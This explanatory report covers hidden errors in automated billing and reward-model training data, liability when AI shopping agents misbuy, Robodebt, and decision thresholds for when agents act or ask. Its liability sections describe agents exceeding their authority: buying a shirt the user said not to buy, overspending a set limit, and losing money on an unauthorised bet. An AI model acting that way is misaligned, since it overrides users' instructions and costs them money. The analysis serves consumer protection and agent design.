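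Suppose 300 of the 10,000 shoppers each left an item on the wrong shelf, and all 200 errors came from these visits. The software wrongly charged 200 of these shoppers for the item and correctly did not charge the other 100. After the 30 refunds, the records list 170 of the 300 as buyers. New software trained on these records could learn that people usually buy the items they leave on the wrong shelf.

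The shop might not discover this by testing the new software against its own records. The table compares software that never makes a mistake with software whose only mistake is charging for every misplaced item.

| Software | Real errors | Agreement with the shop's records |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 0 | 98.3% |
| Charges for every misplaced item | 300 | 98.7% |

The flawless software differs from the records on the 170 errors that nobody reported. The other version differs on only the 130 visits with correct bills, so it scores higher and the shop would choose it, even though it makes 50% more errors than the original software.

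This example assumes the shop trains only on receipts. A company can avoid the problem by having people label some of the video, as Amazon does for Just Walk Out.

Companies often ask people to choose the better of two AI answers, then train a *reward model* to predict such choices and use its scores to help train a chatbot. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how reliable the choices are. Fifty people compared answers, and on some trials Wu showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, then asked them to justify the choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

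Wu then trained reward models on data in which a known share of the choices had been deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered the usual accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few developers would investigate. But the gap between the scores for better and worse answers shrank as more choices were reversed, halving at about 16% for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

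Reversing the 30% of choices that were closest nearly erased what the models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. People may also be least likely to notice mistakes in close choices, since participants in Grassi and colleagues' experiments reported fewer swaps when they had been unsure of their choice.

The shop's 1.7% is far below the shares Wu tested, and receipts differ from opinions about text. But the shop's errors would also be concentrated in unclear cases, such as a carton that disappears behind another shopper. Wu found statistical tests that could detect the reversed choices, but they required either training several models or having data already known to be clean.

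### Errors that leave no trace

If an agent buys the wrong headphones, the customer can see the mistake and send them back, but if it rules out the pair the customer would have liked best, the customer sees no sign of the mistake. The same happens when a recommender never shows someone a film they would have loved.

A company that learns only from complaints and returns will try harder to avoid unwanted parcels than missed opportunities. Suppose an agent could send each of 100 customers an unusual product on approval, and 60 would keep it. If it sends all 100, the company gets 40 returns. If it sends none, there are no returns, and the 60 customers who would have kept the product never find out what they missed. The second policy looks better in the company's records, though most customers would have preferred the first.

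An unwanted parcel takes up the customer's time and may be worse than a missed opportunity, so the agent should not necessarily send the products. But the company can't compare the two if it counts only the returns.

Errors can also leave evidence in the wrong place. When a shop that uses cameras to bill customers fails to charge for a carton, the receipt looks normal and the loss appears later as missing stock, which is hard to distinguish from theft. With a shopping agent, the evidence may be split between several companies.

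### How to find hidden errors

A shop can measure its error rate by having a person check a random sample of receipts against the video. If the person checks 500 of the shop's 10,000 receipts, they should find about ten errors. The shop could then estimate that the true rate was between about 1% and 3.6%. This range is wide, but it rules out the 0.3% estimate based on complaints.

The sample has to be random, because checking only low-confidence purchases, as Just Walk Out's staff do, misses the cases where the software is confident and wrong. Before they see the receipt, the reviewers should also write down what the shopper took, since the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people readily accept an answer someone gives them.

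A check against the facts can reveal a lot. In one investigation described in its fact sheet, the FCC found that only 20 of 17,384 people billed for a service had ever used it. The gene-name studies were also audits, and they needed little more than a program that could recognise a date, plus people to check its results.

An audit of this kind can't show what customers wanted, so a company has to ask them. It could contact a random sample of the people who kept their headphones or stopped replying to a chatbot. Asking only those who complained, or only regular customers, would miss many who had given up. Some of the sample won't reply, and the company shouldn't count them as satisfied.

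The wording of the question also matters, because people asked "Why do you like your new headphones?" may defend whatever they received, much as Johansson and colleagues' participants did. It would be better to ask what they had wanted the headphones for and compare the answer with what the agent bought. A company can learn about options that people never see by showing a few of them at random. It can also ask randomly chosen subscribers whether they want to renew. Einav and colleagues estimated that requiring an active choice every six months would remove about 45% of the extra revenue that comes from inattention.

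Prompt, itemised receipts help customers find errors while they still remember what they bought. The FTC's *Mobile Cramming* (2014) recommended that phone companies show a separate subtotal for other firms' charges. It also suggested that they consider a separate notice for customers who pay automatically, since those customers may never open the bill. If clearer receipts raised the share of errors that customers notice from 30% to 60%, the shop in the example would get 60 complaints instead of 30, and its managers would need to know in advance that this increase was an improvement.

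Software can also look for errors as they happen. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that stop an agent or alert a person when something looks unusual, with stronger monitoring where the stakes are high or the action is hard to undo. It warns that badly calibrated monitors may overwhelm users or miss serious failures. A monitor might catch an order for 72 eggs but could miss an order for one pair of unsuitable headphones, because that order looks normal.

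A complaint can also help a company find errors that nobody reported. The FTC recommended that when a phone company cuts off a firm for unauthorised charges, it should tell everyone the firm had billed, so that they can ask for refunds. Similarly, if a customer at a shop that uses cameras to bill people complains about paying for milk they left among the cereal, the shop could search its footage for other items left on the wrong shelf and refund the customers who never noticed the mistake.

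## Who pays when the inference is wrong

If a shop charges a customer for milk they left among the cereal, it owes them a refund, and the video can prove the mistake. It is less clear who should pay when a shopping agent buys something its user allowed but didn't want.

Suppose on a Wednesday, a customer asks an agent to book a hotel room in Chicago for "next weekend" and spend up to $200. The agent books a non-refundable $180 room for the coming weekend. The customer meant the weekend after that and can't use the room.

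### Where the $180 can end up

The bank that issued the customer's card pays the hotel through a network such as Visa and adds $180 to the customer's bill. The agent provider, the company that runs the agent, may get none of this money. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet at launch.

If nobody steps in, the customer pays $180 for nothing. There are several ways to move the loss:

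- The hotel could refund the customer or change the dates. It would then lose $180 unless it found another guest in three days.
- The issuer could reverse the payment, which is called a *chargeback*. The hotel would lose the money in this case too.
- The issuer could credit the customer and let the hotel keep its money.
- The agent provider could reimburse the customer, since its software chose the date. OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant, according to Wagman, and preserve the customer's usual right to dispute a card payment.

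The network doesn't normally pay, but it writes the rules on which chargebacks a hotel has to accept.

Who should pay depends partly on what the customer allowed the agent to do. The same $180 booking could come about in three ways:

| Case | What the customer wrote | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | "Find a room for next weekend, but don't book it" | The agent booked one |
| Exceeded authority | "Book a room for next weekend, up to $150" | The agent spent $180 |
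| Misread wish | "Book a room for next weekend, up to $200" | The agent chose the wrong weekend |

An agent that buys something without authority, or exceeds the authority it was given, breaks an instruction, and the chat should show this. If the agent misreads what the user wanted, the chat may not show a broken instruction, because the agent may have followed all of them as written.

### The contract with the hotel

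In the US, the customer is probably bound by the hotel booking even if they never agreed to stay that weekend. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew the terms.

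The Act also lets someone cancel the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it.

This would help a customer who typed the wrong date into a hotel booking system with no review page. It fits poorly when a shopping agent makes the booking, because the customer's own software made the mistake. Most booking sites also show a summary before payment, so the hotel could say it offered a chance to correct the date, even though only the agent saw it.

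For other errors, the Act refers courts to the ordinary law of mistake. That law seldom releases someone from a contract when the other side had no reason to suspect a mistake, and a hotel has no reason to doubt a booking for Saturday. The Act therefore makes it fairly clear that the customer has a contract, but has no specific rule for a customer whose own agent misread what they wanted.

### Paying by debit card

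Even with a valid contract, the customer may be able to recover the money through the bank. US law treats debit and credit cards differently. Regulation E covers debit cards, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes it with official comments.

According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. But if the customer gave that person the card or its details, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised unless the customer had already told the bank that the person may no longer use them. Under an official comment, the customer is therefore "fully liable" if, for example, a family member or co-worker who was given the card goes beyond what the customer allowed.

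If a customer lends a co-worker a debit card to buy a $10 lunch, and the co-worker spends $180 on shoes, the bank doesn't have to refund the $180. A shopping agent that exceeds a $150 limit looks much like the co-worker. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that the law presumes such payments are authorised even when the agent does something the customer didn't intend.

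The comparison isn't exact, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the booking as an act of the agent provider, which is an organisation. The customer would then be liable, as with the co-worker, because they gave the provider their card details. Or the court could treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, in which case the customer made the payment themselves. The customer loses $180 either way. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

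A customer who wrote "don't book it" has a better argument, because the agent had no actual authority to buy anything. But if the customer had connected their debit card to the agent weeks earlier, the bank could reply that telling the agent was not enough, because the customer had given the provider the card details and never told the bank to stop the provider's payments.

### Paying by credit card

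Regulation Z covers credit cards and gives the customer two possible arguments. One is that the agent had no authority. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use that doesn't benefit the cardholder, by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The cardholder is liable for at most $50 of such use.

*Apparent authority* exists when a customer has led others to reasonably believe that someone may act for the customer. A hotel that receives a valid payment from a customer's agent could reasonably believe the agent may book, even if the customer had privately told it not to. Goodwin thinks the rule "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its actual authority. The regulation leaves the question to state law, so the answer could differ between states.

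The customer's other argument is that the bill contains an error. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, billing errors include charges for goods or services that the customer didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The official examples include the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place.

This gives customers considerable power in an ordinary dispute. They have 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge to write to the issuer, and they don't have to contact the merchant first. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, and the issuer can't report them as late for doing so. The issuer must finish investigating within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. Customers who don't notice the charge before the 60-day deadline, as many don't with small ones, lose this right.

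But if the agent misread what the customer wanted, the hotel still delivered what it had agreed with the agent. Likewise, if the cart listed the 72 eggs that the investor received, the shop sent the right quantity, even though the shopping list had no eggs on it. Refusing the goods may not help either, since the customer in the official example refuses them because they "did not comply with the contract".

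The regulation's suggested steps for investigating unauthorised charges would also miss the mistake. An issuer might check whether the purchase resembles the customer's earlier ones, whether the goods went to their home, and whether they normally use that shop. These checks can expose a thief, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong headphones from the customer's usual shop and sends them to the right address would pass all three.

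### Visa's rules and the banks' warnings

Visa's Jack Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that the company will use essentially the same rules for purchases made by agents as for any other payment. Under those rules, the outcome depends on whether the customer really intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The hotel clearly processed the booking correctly, but whether the customer "intended to make the purchase" depends on how specifically one describes the purchase. The customer intended to book a room in Chicago, but not for that Saturday.

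KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that several large banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, say customers may have to pay when an AI agent they authorised misunderstands them. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, has also warned that people may be liable for their agents' mistakes. This position matches the text of Regulation E, though banks also stand to gain from it.

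Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet. Lichtenberg writes that at present nobody has to pay the customer back, so the customer bears the loss.

### European and international rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Otherwise the bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the card doesn't by itself prove that the customer consented.

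A customer would have a good case under these rules if they never allowed the agent to make purchases, or if they set a $150 limit that the bank could see. They would not have a good case if they approved the $180 payment, because they consented to it, even if they misunderstood what it was for.

One rule in the directive does take the customer's expectations into account. If a merchant initiates a payment and the customer's permission didn't state the exact amount, the customer has eight weeks to claim a refund if the amount was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could help with a surprisingly large bill, but here the $180 was within the customer's limit and their complaint is about the date.

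Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, customers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days of receiving them without giving a reason. If an AI agent buys sports earbuds for someone who wanted to block out noise on a flight, that person can return them without having to show what they meant or that the agent made a mistake, though they may have to pay the postage.

But the right of withdrawal doesn't cover passenger transport or hotel rooms for specific dates. A hotel that took back a room on Friday night might not be able to resell it by Saturday. The exception makes sense for hotels, but it leaves travellers without this protection for the bookings that are hardest to undo.

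The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an action by an automated system counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it *and* the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

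An agent that ordered 10,000 hotel rooms for one person would probably meet both conditions, but a booking for the wrong weekend looks normal to the hotel, so the contract would stand. The model law also covers only the relationship between the contracting parties, so it wouldn't determine whether the agent provider owes the customer $180.

### The shirt nobody asked the agent to buy

Even when an agent clearly broke an instruction, the customer may struggle to prove it. In a Fortune article, the AI researcher Aashis Luitel describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the customer disputes the charge.

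The shop's record shows that the order came through the customer's account, the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction.

This can happen when the customer connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier. The shop gave the agent an *access token*, a piece of data that lets software use an account without the password. The token still permits purchases, and the shop can't see that today's instruction forbids them.

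Luitel proposes a way to link the records:

1. The agent provider turns the request into specific limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the customer approves them.
2. The provider signs a record that ties these limits to the customer's account, the agent and the task.
3. A reference number for the task goes with every request the agent sends, and each company stores it.
4. Before accepting an order, the shop checks it against the signed limits. Here it would block the purchase.
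5. Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals any later changes.

The shop's check would be the most useful part, because it would stop the purchase before there is anything to dispute. But every company would have to adopt the same system. Google's mandates, the signed records of what a user authorised, provide part of that system. The mandates don't determine who bears the loss, and Google's protocol doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence.

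GLEIF (2026), a foundation that promotes digital identity codes for organisations, argues that existing law can already allocate liability. It says the gaps are mostly practical, such as the lack of reliable evidence of what a customer delegated to an agent. GLEIF would benefit from wider use of identity systems, but it is right that linked records could show a bank that the agent had no authority to buy the shirt.

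Better records would help less in the hotel booking case. They might show that the agent turned "next weekend" into this Saturday's date and that the customer approved the result without noticing, but they wouldn't settle who should pay.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would set duties for shopping agents in the US and require online platforms with more than 50 million US users to give customers' agents access. The discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would bar an agent from acting in ways "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". It would also require the agent to take the care an ordinarily prudent person would, and to keep real-time records that the user can ask to see.

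Because the duty refers to reasonable expectations, it covers more than the customer's literal words. If a customer asks for headphones for a long flight, an agent that buys earbuds designed to let in noise has arguably breached this duty, even if they cost less than the limit. Companies couldn't remove the duties through their terms of service.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the version Warner introduced keeps these duties but doesn't address how to divide losses among customers, sellers, platforms and agent providers. It also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The firm's example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

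The FTC would enforce the Act and could remove a provider from its register. Under the discussion draft, each affected user would count as a separate violation when the FTC set a fine. This would give providers a reason to reduce mistakes, but a fine alone wouldn't return the customer's $180.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

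### American Express's protection

American Express has gone further than the bill by offering to cover some agents' mistakes itself. It issues cards and runs its own payment network, so it can make this promise without first reaching an agreement with other banks. Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 that if a customer asked for green shoes and an agent bought non-refundable red ones, American Express would credit the customer and the merchant wouldn't lose money either.

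The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card from American Express.
- The agent is registered with the company and uses its software tools.
- The agent has sent American Express a statement of what the customer wanted to buy, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that statement.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase, where this is possible.

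American Express's cover would include the full price and other reasonable costs that result directly from the mistake. But the company may refuse a claim if the customer's intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

This exclusion is understandable. Anyone can check whether shoes are green, but a customer who regrets a purchase could always say that it wasn't the "best" one. Without the exclusion, American Express could have to pay whenever people changed their minds. But people are most likely to want an agent's judgement when they ask for the best headphones or a really nice hotel, and the protection may not cover the agent's guesses in those cases.

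In the hotel example, whether the customer gets $180 back depends on the wording of the statement. If it gave the weekend the customer meant, the agent booked the wrong one and the customer should get the money back. If it just said "next weekend", American Express could argue that the booking matched it. If the agent had already changed "next weekend" to the wrong date before the customer authenticated the statement, the booking would match exactly. The protection may therefore not cover an agent that records the customer's request incorrectly.

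It is unclear whether the protection is in force. In May 2026, American Express still said on its website that the protection would apply "in the future" and that full terms and a list of registered agents would follow. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as "currently" the only card company to offer such protection, but gave no start date or terms. Customers should confirm that it covers their card and agent before relying on it.

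### Charging whoever can prevent the mistake most cheaply

Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued in 1970 that making it pay for accidents gives it a reason to prevent them.

Suppose agents make 1,000 hotel bookings and 20 are for the wrong weekend. At $180 each, the mistakes cost $3,600. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of preventing such mistakes.

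| Who acts | What they do | Cost | Mistakes prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Adds software that spots ambiguous dates and asks about them | $50 | 16 | $2,830 |
| Customers | Check every booking carefully | $200 of their time | 12 | $1,960 |
| Hotels | Phone every guest | $2,000 | 16 | $880 |

The card issuer isn't in the table because it usually sees the hotel's name and the price but not the dates. The provider can prevent the most loss for the least money. But if customers bear the loss, the provider saves nothing by spending the $50, although it may keep more customers. If it had to reimburse them, it would spend $50 to avoid paying $2,880.

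Wagman points to a precedent in the card industry's move to chip cards. The card networks made whichever side had not adopted chips pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. A shop with an old terminal could then lose money on a fake card, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade the terminal.

The comparison also shows the main difficulty, which is that it is much harder to check what someone meant by "next weekend" than whether a terminal accepts chips. If providers always had to pay, a customer whose plans had changed could claim that the agent had chosen the wrong dates. Investigating the claim could easily cost more than $180.

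The easiest way to prevent a mistake also varies. A customer who knows the date can type it in a second, and one who never pays for mistakes caused by vague instructions has less reason to write clear ones. In another case, a hotel might have caused the mistake by hiding the date on a confusing page. Some people run agents on their own computers, which makes them both customer and provider. The discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act counts them as providers.

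Providers might also respond by asking about everything, refusing vague requests or charging more. Careful customers would then be worse off because of other people's mistakes. But a known risk is easier to insure, and a small fee on every booking may be better than an occasional loss of $180. If losses came to $3,600 per 1,000 bookings, full cover would cost $3.60 a booking before administration, and less if the provider prevented most of the mistakes.

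A compromise would be to make the provider pay when its agent fills in a detail that can be checked, such as a date, and doesn't show it clearly before payment. The screen the customer saw would settle most of these disputes, so nobody would have to work out what the customer was thinking. A customer who asked for a "really nice" hotel and was disappointed would still bear the loss. This rule would leave some real mistakes uncompensated, but the provider would pay for guesses it could have shown the customer and didn't.

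The industry may not agree on such a rule on its own. As Wagman points out, AI labs, payment companies and shops are writing the technical standards, and each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but like a shop that charges for an inferred purchase, it acted on its estimates and left people to disprove them.

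Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period, such as a year. Robodebt divided this total evenly across the fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported, the system treated the difference as undeclared earnings and calculated a debt.

Averaging works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, and then loses their job. They claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly report no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the system calculates that they earned A$1,000 in each one. They then appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while claiming benefits.

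The government asked people to confirm or correct the figures, and used the average if they didn't supply other evidence. Some had to find payslips that were several years old. Some had moved and never received the letter, so the system used the average because they hadn't replied.

Deanna Amato, a local government worker, was one of the people who challenged a debt in court. The government had claimed she owed about A$2,750 and had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700 towards the debt. When officials recalculated the debt from actual pay records, it came to A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, because averaged income was not enough to show that Amato owed it.

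Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement for other victims in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the averages couldn't show who or by how much.

The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts, and pay a further A$112 million in the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Together, the two additional payments come to 78% of the amount it had wrongly collected, before legal costs.

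In 2023, a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages this way might not be lawful. The commission also heard from families of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The government was well placed to prevent these errors. It could require employers to hand over pay records, and its staff had often done so before Robodebt. A former casual worker, however, might have had to ask an employer that no longer existed. Robodebt saved the government the cost of these checks by shifting them to people who were less able to do them.

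A US credit card customer who disputes a $180 charge is, at least at first, in a better position than people were under Robodebt. The customer can withhold the money, and the issuer can't reject the complaint without a reasonable investigation. Robodebt let the government take a person's tax refund based on an average, and the person then had to show that the average was wrong.

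## Calculating when to act, ask or do nothing

A shopping agent that is 95% sure what its user wants can buy the item, ask first or do nothing. The best choice depends on how much a right purchase is worth, how much harm a wrong one does and how much asking would bother the user. With a figure for each, the agent can find the best choice with a short calculation.

### LookOut

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this kind of calculation to office software in 1999. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes his program LookOut, which read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to check.

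Without the option of asking the user, there are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Horvitz gave each outcome a value and calculated how likely the user must be to want the action for acting to be better on average than doing nothing. This threshold changes with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold falls.

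A question usually annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted action does, but it slows down a user who wanted the action. Letting the program ask therefore produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. LookOut's users could set these thresholds.

### Deriving the two thresholds

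Suppose an agent is considering a $60 pair of headphones for its user. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is right and the user wants this pair.
- *b* is the benefit of a right purchase.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong purchase.
- *c* is the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time and attention.

Doing nothing counts as zero. If the agent buys the headphones without asking, the average result is:

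Act = p × b − (1 − p) × L

If the agent asks "Shall I buy these?" and the answer is reliable, it buys the headphones only if the user wants them. The user gets the benefit just as often and never suffers the loss, but always pays for the question:

Ask = p × b − c

Asking is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit, p × b, is greater than the burden of asking, c, so **p must exceed c/b**. Acting and asking bring the same benefit, so acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a wrong guess, (1 − p) × L, is less than c. This means **p must exceed 1 − c/L**.

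If b is $10 and c is $0.50, the lower threshold is 5%. If the shop doesn't accept returns, L is $60 and the upper threshold is 99.2%.

| Chance the guess is right | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$57.90 | −$0.20 | $0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −$25.00 | $4.50 | $0 | Ask |
| 95% | $6.50 | $9.00 | $0 | Ask |
| 99.5% | $9.65 | $9.45 | $0 | Act |

If the user can return the headphones for $5 in postage and trouble, the upper threshold falls to 90%, so an agent that is 95% sure should buy them without asking. The option to return them raises the acceptable chance of error from 0.8% to 10%, which makes more difference than most improvements in prediction would.

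With a $5 loss, asking is never the best choice if a question costs more than $3.33, perhaps because the user is driving. The agent should then act if p exceeds L/(b + L), which is 33%, and otherwise do nothing.

These formulas apply to a confirmation, where the agent does nothing if the user says "no". *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, assumes instead that asking resolves the doubt and the user still gets the benefit. This suits a clarifying question such as "Which pair would you like?" Asking is then worth b − c, and the upper threshold becomes 1 − c/(b + L), or 99.3% for the $60 headphones, almost the same as before. The lower threshold disappears, because a 50-cent question that leads to a $10 benefit is worth asking even if the agent's own guess is almost certainly wrong.

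### When someone else sets the threshold

The company that runs the agent may bear only part of the loss. If it pays a tenth of the $60, its L is $6 and its threshold falls to 91.7%. If the agent is 95% sure, buying without asking has an expected loss of $3, of which the company pays $0.30 and the user $2.70. The company's share is less than the $0.50 cost of asking, so it would have the agent buy the headphones, although asking would cost the company and the user less in total.

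This assumes the company counts the user's time at its full value. If it counted only half, its threshold would rise to 95.8%. Its threshold will be lower if asking a question can also lose the company a sale, or a fee like the one Intercom earns when a customer leaves after an answer from Fin. Making the company pay the whole $60 would raise its threshold to 99.2% without a regulator having to inspect its software.

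### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with a piece of information than without it. For the headphones that can't be returned, an agent that is 95% sure can expect $6.50 if it buys now and $9.50 if it first learns the answer for free. The answer is worth $3, which is more than the $0.50 cost of asking. If the agent is 99.5% sure, the answer is worth only $0.30, which is less than the cost of asking. This method gives the same thresholds as before, but it also works when the agent has many possible purchases and questions to choose from.

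An answer is useful only if it could change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can spend resources to check a remembered fact.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vague requests. An agent should act if one action suits every preference the user might have. It should ask if it could satisfy each preference but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change. The earlier agent that considered only headphones listed at $138.88 or less had found an action that suited both meanings of "under $150". The models in this study often asked or proposed changes even when one action would have suited every possible preference.

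*Information gain* measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether or not anything important depends on it. Suppose the agent could also ask which of eight equally likely colours of wrapping paper the user prefers. The answer would provide three bits of information. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Asking whether the user wants the headphones, when the agent is already 95% sure, provides only about 0.3 bits. But if the wrong paper costs the user 10 cents, the answer about paper is worth at most 9 cents, while the answer about headphones is worth $3.

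### How language models estimate it

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the figures for this calculation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each possible question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change those probabilities. The agent then calculates how much the answer would improve its choice on average and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

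The tests included guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping from incomplete requests. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and question penalty. In a guessing game with a fairly high penalty for each question, it scored 5.01 points against 3.65 for the best alternative. When the penalty doubled, a simple confidence threshold scored 2.28 against the method's 1.38. When it doubled again, the method lost 0.96 points, while an agent that never asked scored zero. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and newer models may make better estimates.

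Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of other agents. The researchers knew each simulated user's goal, and rewarded a question according to how much its answer raised the probability the model assigned to that goal. Ignoring an adjustment for length, a question whose answer raised the probability from 20% to 80% would score ln(80 ÷ 20), or 1.39. Asking nothing scored zero, and a question scored below zero if its answer lowered the probability.

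Across five agents handling retail and airline requests, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model more than four times the size, which asked 2.6 questions per task, success fell slightly to 23.0%. In a separate test, raising the limit on questions helped at first, but success eventually levelled off or fell. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

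An agent also needs to know what it is unsure about. It may have low confidence because a shop sells hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a colour. Asking the user helps with the missing colour, but the agent can deal with the similar shirts by searching more carefully. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had models give two figures at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. If the request scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for incompleteness, the agent asked the user for clarification.

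Matsnev tested this on tasks, half of which lacked a detail. The measure was F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. On simulated household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68 out of 1, 73% higher than with a single confidence score. On shopping tasks it was only 0.46, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 asked about roughly one in ten of the incomplete requests. The extra figure also seemed to distract the models slightly. Across all the tests, they succeeded 27.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% with the single score.

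An agent can sometimes find missing information without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long an agent should search before interrupting the user. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### Limiting the number of questions

A simpler approach is to cap the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested an "interruption budget" of one, two or three questions per task. Eight language models handled customer service and shopping tasks for simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Required exchanges, such as identity checks, didn't count towards the limit.

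The researchers also measured how much attention the questions took. Each question counted as one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, as judged by another language model. A clear question that only the user could answer therefore scored little more than one unit, while an equally clear question that the user had already answered scored nearly two. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with this measure about which was more tiring 75% of the time, ignoring ties.

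| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Reward points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With unlimited questions, the agents earned an average of 49.4 points out of 100. With question budgets, they earned 86–94% of that total, but these percentages understate the effect of the budgets because agents that asked nothing already earned about 35 points. Limiting agents to one question removed about half of the points gained by asking.

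The number of questions a model asked did not predict how much it gained. On telecoms tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, or about one point per question. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points, or about 20 per question.

Models that are better at asking questions should also be allowed to ask more of them. When the researchers valued each unit of attention at three reward points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

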